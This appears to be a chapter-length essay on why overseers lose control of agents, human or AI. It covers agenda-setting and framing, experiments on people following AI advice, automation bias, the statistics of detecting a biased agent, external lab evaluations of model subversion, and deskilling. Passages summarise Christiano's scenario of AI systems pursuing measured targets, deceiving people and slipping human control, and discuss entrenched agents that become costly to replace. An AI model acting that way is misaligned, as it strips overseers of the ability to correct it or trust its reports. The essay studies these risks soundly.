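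Most boards can amend a proposal. Here, that power would end the agent's advantage because the overseer could write in 100, but only if she knew enough to write a workable plan of her own. She could also refuse and wait for a better offer, though the model has only one vote.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their theory on school budgets in Oregon, where school officials proposed a budget and local voters accepted or refused it. If voters refused, the district received a fallback amount, which state law based largely on the district's 1916 tax revenue, increased by 6% a year. The fallback therefore had little to do with what the schools now needed. In some districts, it was too low to keep the schools open, and a few closed for months after voters refused the proposed budget.

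In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed votes in 111 of these districts on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Officials could hold another vote if voters rejected a budget, and 42 districts needed two to four votes. The researchers estimated that schools could not open on less than about $211 per pupil. Proposed spending was about 14% higher in districts with fallbacks just below this threshold than in those with fallbacks just above it.

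But above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback was associated with proposals about 2% higher, whereas the simple model predicts lower ones. An earlier version of the theory, in which officials don't know who will turn out to vote, allows either result. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that a threat of closure raises budgets, but not that every small improvement in the fallback lowers them.

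Voters' ignorance of state aid seems to have mattered more than the threat. Districts received aid averaging $229 per pupil whatever the result of the vote, but voters acted as if this money didn't exist. Ladha and colleagues estimated that this raised proposed spending by about 30%. Overlooking the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was, since nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted it.

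A later change in the law provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon set the fallback at or above the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

District size may also matter. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts relied on inadequate fallback budgets in the early 1980s. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) reports that, in 544 New York districts, officials in large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while those in small districts proposed something closer to what the typical voter wanted.

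### Lists, defaults and descriptions

An agent can influence the result even when the overseer is free to choose any option. Research on retirement savers, cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has found that people tend to stay with the default option and to spread their money across whatever funds are on the menu. Suppose the nonprofit's board likewise split its money evenly across a list of five clinic sites, four of them in market towns. It would spend 80% of the money in the towns, even if all five sites deserved to be on the list.

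The order of votes can matter as much as the list of options. On the three-member board described earlier, a majority preferred the villages to the town, the town to a mobile clinic, and a mobile clinic to the villages. If the chief executive wants the town, she can ask the board to choose first between the villages and the mobile clinic. The mobile clinic wins that vote and then loses to the town. Other orders would have led to the villages or the mobile clinic. Each vote is fair, and she may have chosen the order only to keep the meeting short.

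A default changes what happens if the overseer does nothing. Suppose the chief executive writes to the board that she will spend 120 unless it objects by Friday. The board would prefer 100, but it would have to call an emergency meeting to object. If the board considers the meeting as bad as overspending by 20, it will not object.

She also has to choose how to describe the risks. *CoBRA* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on this, in which people chose between treatment programmes for a disease. They tended to prefer the safe programme when they read that 200 people would be saved, but were more willing to gamble when they read that 400 would die, although the outcomes were the same. *CogBias* (2026) reports that reviews of many such studies have found this *framing effect* to be robust but moderate in size.

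Renting a building would let the nonprofit treat 1,000 patients for certain. It would also leave untreated 1,400 people whom a successful new building could have served. Both descriptions are true, so an honest chief executive could give the board either one. Without meaning to mislead, she may give the one that matches how she already thinks about the choice. The board can protect itself by asking for both descriptions.

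AI advisers are also susceptible to framing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same probability sometimes as a chance of gain and sometimes as a chance of loss. This changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Most changes were in how uncertain the advice was, and few were outright reversals. Human raters also perceived different levels of risk, so the wording of a question can affect how dangerous an option seems to the reader of the answer. Putting the probabilities into a standard form made the advice much more consistent.

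### How far people follow AI advice

Experiments can show how much an AI adviser's attitude to risk affects the choices of the people it advises. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. The participants then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their choices. Their bonus depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

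The researchers gave the same product information to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio. Its expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4o's portfolio, and its volatility was 6.3 points higher. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios at random, without learning which model had produced it.

About 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% revised their choices, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. The advice led people to adopt part of one model's attitude to risk, but did not change the return they could expect for each unit of risk.

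Following advice partway does much less damage than following it fully. Suppose the nonprofit's board, which wanted half of its reserve in the risky project, moves 37% of the way towards the bold agent's 150%. It then invests 87%, which is worth about $68,000 a year to it. Its own choice was worth $150,000, and the agent's was as bad as losing $450,000. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the board's own choice, so going 37% of the way costs only about 14% as much as going all the way.

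People can protect themselves better if they can tell good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to do this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants had come to trust the assistant.

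When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants had no way to recognise the bad adviser, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, AI assistants persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

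The questions were deliberately hard, and students who tried them beforehand got slightly fewer than half right, so participants had little knowledge to fall back on. An overseer who knows her field might do better, but she rarely gets to see the correct answers, and none exist when she and her agent disagree about values. She can find out later that a clinic treated fewer patients than the agent forecast, but no later event will prove that the villages should have come first.

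Aghion and Tirole's overseer knows when she is ignorant, but AI advice may also make an overseer less aware of what she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Participants largely stopped saying "I don't know", were right less often, and became much more confident. The paper cites similar experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted a mistaken AI system became less accurate but more confident, even when they had a financial incentive to be right. An overseer who is wrong but confident won't ask for more information, because she thinks she already has it.

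### A committee that has stopped objecting

The committee in *AI 2027* raises no objection to the treaty that its AI systems negotiate. According to Kokotajlo, it used to object, but each time the AI systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and the members came to agree and approved the original plan. They eventually decided that objecting was a waste of time.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay proposed the term *epistemic handoff* for a related case, in which a president makes every decision himself but bases all of them on briefings and analyses from an AI system. The commenter thought this starts to look like a decision handoff in disguise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president may feel fully informed while his *E* is close to zero, because he knows only what the agent chose to tell him. Separate briefings from five copies of the same system wouldn't help him much.

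The committee may nonetheless be right to defer if the agent is well informed and has aims close to its own. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, an overseer who learns the facts for herself gains 1 − α*e* of her best project's value, compared with leaving the matter to the agent. If the agent knows the facts 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9) and its favourite project gives her 60% of that value (α = 0.6), she gains 46%. If those figures rise to 99% and 95%, she gains about 6%, which may not justify the delay.

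The committee can learn little about either condition from its own changes of mind. Suppose the AI systems can convince its members 95% of the time when the systems are right and 90% of the time when they are wrong. If the members initially thought the systems had a 50% chance of being right, being convinced should raise their estimate only to about 51%. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer, so persuasion may often be this uninformative.

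Forecasts whose results the members can check are better evidence. If the systems correctly predicted how other governments would respond to the last ten proposals, the committee has good reason to trust their next prediction. That record supports deferring to them only about facts. A patient can sensibly accept a doctor's view of which drug will prolong her life and still decide for herself whether she wants a longer life or a more comfortable one. If the doctor persuades her that she was wrong about what she wants, she may have learned something about herself, or she may have adopted the doctor's values. She could tell more easily if, before the conversation, she had written down what she wanted.

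The committee could also record its priorities before it hears a recommendation, and then separate its objections about facts from its objections about priorities. We would expect better-informed AI systems to win every argument about facts, but the committee should be more worried if they also win every argument about priorities, even if all its members now sincerely agree.

### A chief executive with a private adviser

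An AI adviser can also affect overseers who never consult it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who finds possible deals and must assess them. She can judge about half of them correctly alone. When she can't judge a deal, she can ask the board, which usually can, but asking reveals that she was stuck. An independent board will then replace her with someone who may be more able. To keep her asking, the shareholders have to choose directors friendly enough to sometimes keep her on even when a replacement would be better.

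Now suppose she also has an AI system, which she can consult privately and with almost no downside. If the board would solve 80% of the problems she can't solve alone and the AI system would solve 60%, asking the board raises her chance of success by 20 percentage points instead of 80. If her pay stays the same, the highest risk of dismissal she will accept to ask the board falls by three quarters.

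In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira gives the example of a chief executive considering an acquisition. She would once have asked the directors early on about the risks and how well the two companies fit. Now that an AI system can quickly give her summaries and scenarios, she may feel less need to involve them, so the board contributes less and sees less of how she reaches the decision.

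In the model, shareholders respond by choosing an even less independent board, so that the chief executive will keep sharing information. She becomes harder to dismiss but earns less, and is no better off overall. An AI system that solves problems in the board's place reduces the company's value, while one that makes the chief executive more capable can raise it. Both lead to lower pay for her and a less independent board.

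Giving the board its own AI system restores only part of the monitoring, unless AI improves the directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's. Ferreira thinks this unlikely because chief executives use AI every day, while most independent directors work part-time.

These results are theoretical and depend on the chief executive's fear of losing her job. If she didn't mind being dismissed, she would ask the board, which gives the best advice in the model. The model also assumes that the company can't stop her from using AI or see when she does. Ferreira and Li cite a survey in which AI use by top executives grew by more than 50% in 2025, but the survey doesn't show whether those executives told their boards less.

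This can happen without her breaking a rule or lying. If the board never ordered her to consult it about acquisitions, she is free to consult the AI system instead. In the model, the AI system only gives correct or incorrect answers, but a real one may also have preferences, such as the preference for protective options that Park found in commercial models. The board would then approve plans that reflect those preferences without ever having spoken to the AI system.

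## Why a difference in values is hard for oversight to see

A board that worries about its chief executive's judgement can check her decisions afterwards, but a bias is harder to detect than a broken rule. One unlicensed nurse in the staff files is enough to show that she broke the hiring rule. If she favours the towns when she awards grants, the board can't tell from any single grant, because she has a decent reason for each one. It can detect the bias only by looking across many decisions, and only if it knows how they would have come out without it.

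### How many cases it takes to find a tilt

Suppose an agent approves or rejects grant applications for the nonprofit, and exactly half of them deserve approval by the board's standards. The agent leans towards approval and approves 55%. The board wants an 80% chance of noticing this, which statisticians call *power*, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an agent with no tilt, the *significance level*. The number of decisions it must examine is about

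(1.96√[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] + 0.84√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)])² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the proper approval rate, *p*₁ is the agent's, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the board's two standards. This comes to about 780 decisions. If the agent approves 51%, it comes to about 19,600.

A tilt one fifth as large therefore takes about 25 times as many cases to find, and it does more damage before it is found. The agent at 55% approves about 39 applications too many over 780 decisions, while the agent at 51% approves about 196 too many over 19,600.

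Broken rules are far easier to find than a tilt in the agent's decisions. If the agent exceeded the $20,000 limit in 1% of its grants, a board that checked 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, which is enough to show that the agent broke the rule. A tilt of one percentage point affects the same proportion of decisions but takes about 65 times as many cases to detect.

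The chief executive who favoured the towns in 60 of every 100 choices had a larger tilt, and the board would need about 190 choices to detect it. At 100 choices a year, that would take nearly two years, and the villages would have lost about 1,550 visits by then. Even this assumes that the board can tell which side each choice favoured and knows that an even split would have been right.

Usually the board doesn't know the proper rate. It could give a second agent a random half of the applications and compare the two, as researchers did with asylum judges, but each agent would then have to decide roughly 1,560 cases. The comparison would show only that the agents differ, not which one is tilted. If both were copies of the same AI model, they would probably be tilted the same way, and the comparison would not reveal it.

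A better method is for a board member to decide some of the same applications without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose ordinary differences of opinion would make the two disagree in 10% of cases, half in each direction, and the tilt adds another 5% in which only the agent approves. About 470 cases would then be enough to detect the tilt. But the board also has to know what to look for. If it tests for twenty possible tilts, such as favoring towns over villages or large groups over small ones, it should expect one false alarm even if the agent has none of them. Guarding against that roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

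Sample size is a smaller obstacle with AI agents than with people, because an overseer can give a model the same application a thousand times, or two versions that differ only in whether the clinic is in a village or a town. A board could not test a chief executive this way. But the invented applications may lack whatever influences the model in real work, and someone still has to decide how much the clinic's location should matter.

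### Why measuring part of a job can make the rest worse

The board could save itself this work by tracking a few figures, such as the number of patients the clinics treat, but this can backfire. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why. When a job has several parts and the overseer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured parts draws effort away from the others, as with the teachers paid by test scores.

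Suppose a chief executive works 50 hours a week and divides them between increasing patient numbers, which the board can measure, and improving the quality of care, which it can't. Spending *h* hours on either one produces √*h* units of value for the board, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If she cares about both equally, she spends 25 hours on each and produces 10 units in total. The board then offers a bonus that makes patient numbers matter twice as much to her, so she now prefers to spend 40 hours on numbers and 10 on quality. The value from patient numbers rises by 26%, the value from quality falls by 37%, and the total drops to about 9.5 units. The board can measure only the rise, so her performance appears to have improved.

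This can happen even if she isn't greedy, because an obedient agent will also take a target seriously as a sign of what the board wants. Holmström and Milgrom suggested that, besides paying a fixed salary, an overseer can divide the work between agents, giving one the parts that are easy to measure and another the rest.

Training can make an AI system better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's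 stated satisfaction and helping them live well. The easily measured goal in each pair is already much easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap.

### When a check is worth its cost

Careful review takes time, so a sensible overseer checks a decision only when the expected gain outweighs the time spent. The expected gain is *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong by the overseer's standards, *d* is the chance that a review would reveal this, and *L* is the loss that correcting the decision would avoid.

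Suppose looking up a nurse's licence costs $2. If 1% of nurses have no licence, the check always reveals this, and each unlicensed nurse would cost the nonprofit $10,000, then a check is worth $100 on average. Reviewing a grant application properly takes $200 of a board member's time. If the agent's values skew its handling of 5% of applications, each skewed application costs the nonprofit $1,000, and a reviewer would recognise half of them, then a review is worth only $25 on average. The board will sensibly look up every licence and not review the grant applications, so it can truthfully report that its checks found nothing wrong even while the agent's values are affecting grants.

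A review also helps the board learn about the agent, a benefit this reasoning leaves out by treating each review only as a chance to correct one decision. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 applications a year and a tilt that affects 5% of them costs $500,000 a year. A study that decided 470 applications again would cost $94,000 and have an 80% chance of revealing the tilt. If the board thinks the system is equally likely to have such a tilt or none, the study is worth about $200,000 a year. With 1,000 applications a year, it would take nearly five years to pay for itself.

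So it can be worthwhile to review a sample of an agent's decisions for a tilt even when no single review is. But someone has to plan and budget for the whole sample in advance, because an overseer who decides case by case whether to review will never collect it.

### Approving without looking

Some overseers approve every action before the agent carries it out, which should mean they check every case. Claude Code works this way by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's findings on how users exercised this control. Users gradually gave the agent more freedom, which Anthropic described as a steady accumulation of trust, though some were probably just changing a setting to suit their preferences.

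According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This may catch more mistakes, but it is a poor way to detect a difference in values that skews the agent's choices, because no single step looks like trouble.

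When the agent does ask for permission, users approve 93% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved without reading. An overseer could test whether users read the requests by planting some that a careful reader would refuse and counting how many are approved.

Psychologists who have run similar tests call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted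 the gauges, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

Experts are less prone to automation bias, but they still show it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) studied 27 radiologists as they rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
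|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These reviewers had the evidence in front of them, on a gauge or in an image. A board member who reads the chief executive's recommendation before the application has no similar evidence of the executive's priorities. This is another reason for reviewers to write down their own decisions before they read a recommendation, while they still have the skill to make them.

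### What outside reviewers can find

Outsiders may notice problems that an overseer has stopped looking for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It acknowledged that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expected.

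Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

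The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't look for evidence the company had not collected. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access", so that evaluators could understand Anthropic's systems about as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

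Deeper access let METR form its own view on a matter of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, readers can't fully check the evidence behind METR's assessments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative because it could help other developers move faster, though METR was able to disclose the redactions.

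In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
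| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Embedded evaluators can see things that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it.

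OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than its employees do. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides which further requests to grant, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo says it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

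NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

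Most of these evaluators look for deception, subversion and other misbehaviour, which is sensible because the consequences could be grave. A model that followed every order but ranked its users' interests differently than its overseers would could pass these tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise focused on whether AI agents could start running without permission. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR's report excluded cases in which AI systems undermine human control indirectly.

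Embedded evaluators could also look for tilts in a model's choices. Transluce will have many transcripts, and it could count which options a model chooses when its instructions don't cover a decision. It would still need a standard to compare those choices with. OpenAI could use its own published specification, but a nonprofit using an OpenAI model would want to use its board's priorities.

### Does a more capable agent make the loss larger?

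Christiano thinks that oversight will become less effective as AI systems grow more capable. In his scenario, people at first notice when a measured target goes wrong and replace it with a better one. As the economy grows more complex, correcting targets becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate that too, and the automated systems pursue measured targets of their own. Police forces create a false sense of security, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good. The process starts with ordinary targets, but by this stage the systems deceive people and are no longer obedient. Christiano doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

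In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that research on delegation doesn't support this fear. Economists call the extra benefit an agent gets from knowing or doing things others can't see an *agency rent*. *Agency loss* is how much worse the overseer does than it would with a fully informed agent who shared its aims. Hanson expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Most models already assume agents who reason perfectly, yet typically find only modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He argues that it's far from obvious the child would do worse with a more capable manager, and he suspects the child would do better.

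Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded in 2020 that the research does little to settle the dispute. Economists seldom study an overseer who is less capable than the agent, and after an extensive search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the overseer reasons less well. Nearly all models also assume that the overseer knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show how often an agent will do something harmful that nobody had thought of. The models' results depend heavily on their details, so a modest loss in one setting is weak evidence that the loss will be modest in another.

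Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that real overseers are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if their unawareness explained many real failures, economists would have had good reason to add it to their models. Carlier and Davidson answered that economists had told them there is little to learn from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of the supply and demand model, which is still useful.

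Part of the disagreement is about whether "worse" means a larger agency loss or less value for the child. Suppose the monarch's kingdom produces 100 units of value under an average manager, who spends 80 of them as the child would wish, so the agency loss is 20. A better manager raises production to 300. If the loss grows in proportion, as Hanson expects, the child gets 240 and the loss is 60. If the new manager's values differ more and only half of the spending suits the child, the loss rises to 150, but the child also gets 150, nearly twice the original 80. The child would do worse than under the average manager only if the share fell below about 27%.

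Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he wasn't predicting unusually high agency rents. He expects people to grow richer for a while, but he worries that AI systems will gradually gain more influence over the future than humans have. Growth in total wealth doesn't rule this out, though the worry doesn't show that people would be better off without the systems. Carlier and Davidson still think it would be useful to model how large the rents might be, partly because competition could keep them low if AI systems are easy to copy.

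Hanson's claim holds for an agent whose knowledge improves while its values and options stay fixed. As in the model of spending on the towns, better information alone never makes such an agent worse to use. But he limits the claim to cases where all else is equal, and his list of what makes delegation harder includes hidden actions and hidden information. A large gap in ability could make both more common. It would also reduce *d*, the chance that a review reveals a wrong decision. If *d* fell from 50% to 10%, the value of reviewing a grant application would fall from $25 to $5.

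## How control weakens as delegation continues

Oversight can weaken even if the agent, its orders and the rules for dismissing it all stay the same, for instance because reviewers get out of practice. An arrangement that suits an overseer in its first year may therefore suit her much less in its tenth.

### Overseers lose the skill to check

People who have done a job can usually tell when somebody else does it badly. Once they delegate it, they stop practising. They may also hand over the hardest and slowest cases first, which often taught them the most.

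The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% after, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

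All the doctors got the AI system at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from whatever else changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as we would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. With the system, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps they had lost skill that the system only partly replaced, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas.

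*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published criticisms by other doctors. One is that the doctors in the study found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

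| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was better or worse afterwards than at the start. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the loss of skill may fade once the AI system is gone. But the experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the system, so they may never have come to rely on it.

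*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who started with high rates improved. The team included developers of the AI system. Together, these studies make a quick and lasting loss of skill look unlikely, at least in colonoscopy.

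A gradual loss of control, in which overseers forget how to do the work they delegate, is more plausible than a sudden one. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

New staff may never learn to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers, most of them junior, a task that required an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone checking an AI system's code needs. Anthropic, where the researchers designed the trial, reports that the four developers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged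 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse on their own after about ten minutes of AI help. In one experiment, people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant, then worked alone. The assisted group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. An earlier version of the experiment produced a wider gap, 57% against 73%, but its exclusion rules probably removed more weak solvers from the unassisted group than from the assisted one.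 Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some participants may have lost patience rather than ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, people asked for more AI help when each request cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the nonprofit's reviewers also became a fifth less likely to recognise a skewed grant decision, the value of reviewing one would fall from $25 to $20. By this rough estimate the loss is modest, but it would be far greater if the reviewers forgot how to do the work at all, as the accountants did.

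Losing a skill may not matter if a better tool does the same job. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that, fifteen or twenty years later, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. But an overseer also uses her skill to notice where the agent's choices differ from the ones she would make, and a more skilful agent doesn't do that for her.

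The obvious remedy is for overseers to keep doing some of the work. Board members who decide a sample of grant applications before seeing the agent's answers both test the agent and stay in practice. Redesigning the AI system may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that a changed interface can reduce how much thinking people hand over to an assistant, but that it is harder to get people to do better alone than those who never had AI help, and earlier designs had not done so. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

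### Agents become costly to replace

An overseer who does notice a problem may be unable to dismiss the agent without losing too much. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain how managers can bring this about by investing the company's money in things that are worth more under them than under any successor. Once the company has spent the money, the board can only compare what the business is worth with its current manager and what it is worth without her. The larger the difference, the more pay or freedom she can demand.

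Suppose the nonprofit has $2 million to spend, and its chief executive made her career in telemedicine. Ordinary clinics would provide 20,000 visits a year under any competent manager. A telemedicine system would provide 19,000 under her but only 12,000 under anyone else. The clinics are the better choice, but if the board approves the telemedicine system, dismissing her would then mean losing 7,000 visits a year. If the board dislikes her preference for the towns as much as losing 5,000 visits, it would have replaced her before the investment but will keep her afterwards.

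This works only if the investment is hard to undo. A specialised plant that the company could sell only at a large loss would protect her, but extra staff would not, because a successor could dismiss them. Shleifer and Vishny think the same thing happens at every level of an organisation. A secretary can keep files that nobody else understands, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

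Loyalty can also tie a company to its manager. Employees may accept low pay now because they trust her promise of promotion later, and they may leave if she does. Shleifer and Vishny mention the film-maker Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop working with Warner if his friend Steve Ross stopped being chief executive. They use such relationships to explain why a company's share price may jump when an executive dies, even though firing him would have been a mistake. A fired executive can take the relationships with him, but if he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay him.

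The evidence for deliberate entrenchment is indirect. Shleifer and Vishny cite managers who overpaid for acquisitions, but they admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers do this because they enjoy it. The motive makes little difference to an overseer. The chief executive may sincerely believe in telemedicine and never think about keeping her job, and the board would still lose 7,000 visits by replacing her. Even a well-run board can face this problem. According to *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment*, a manager's past decisions keep affecting results after she leaves, so the board can't tell how much of the later performance to credit to her successor. This makes it harder to give the successor good incentives.

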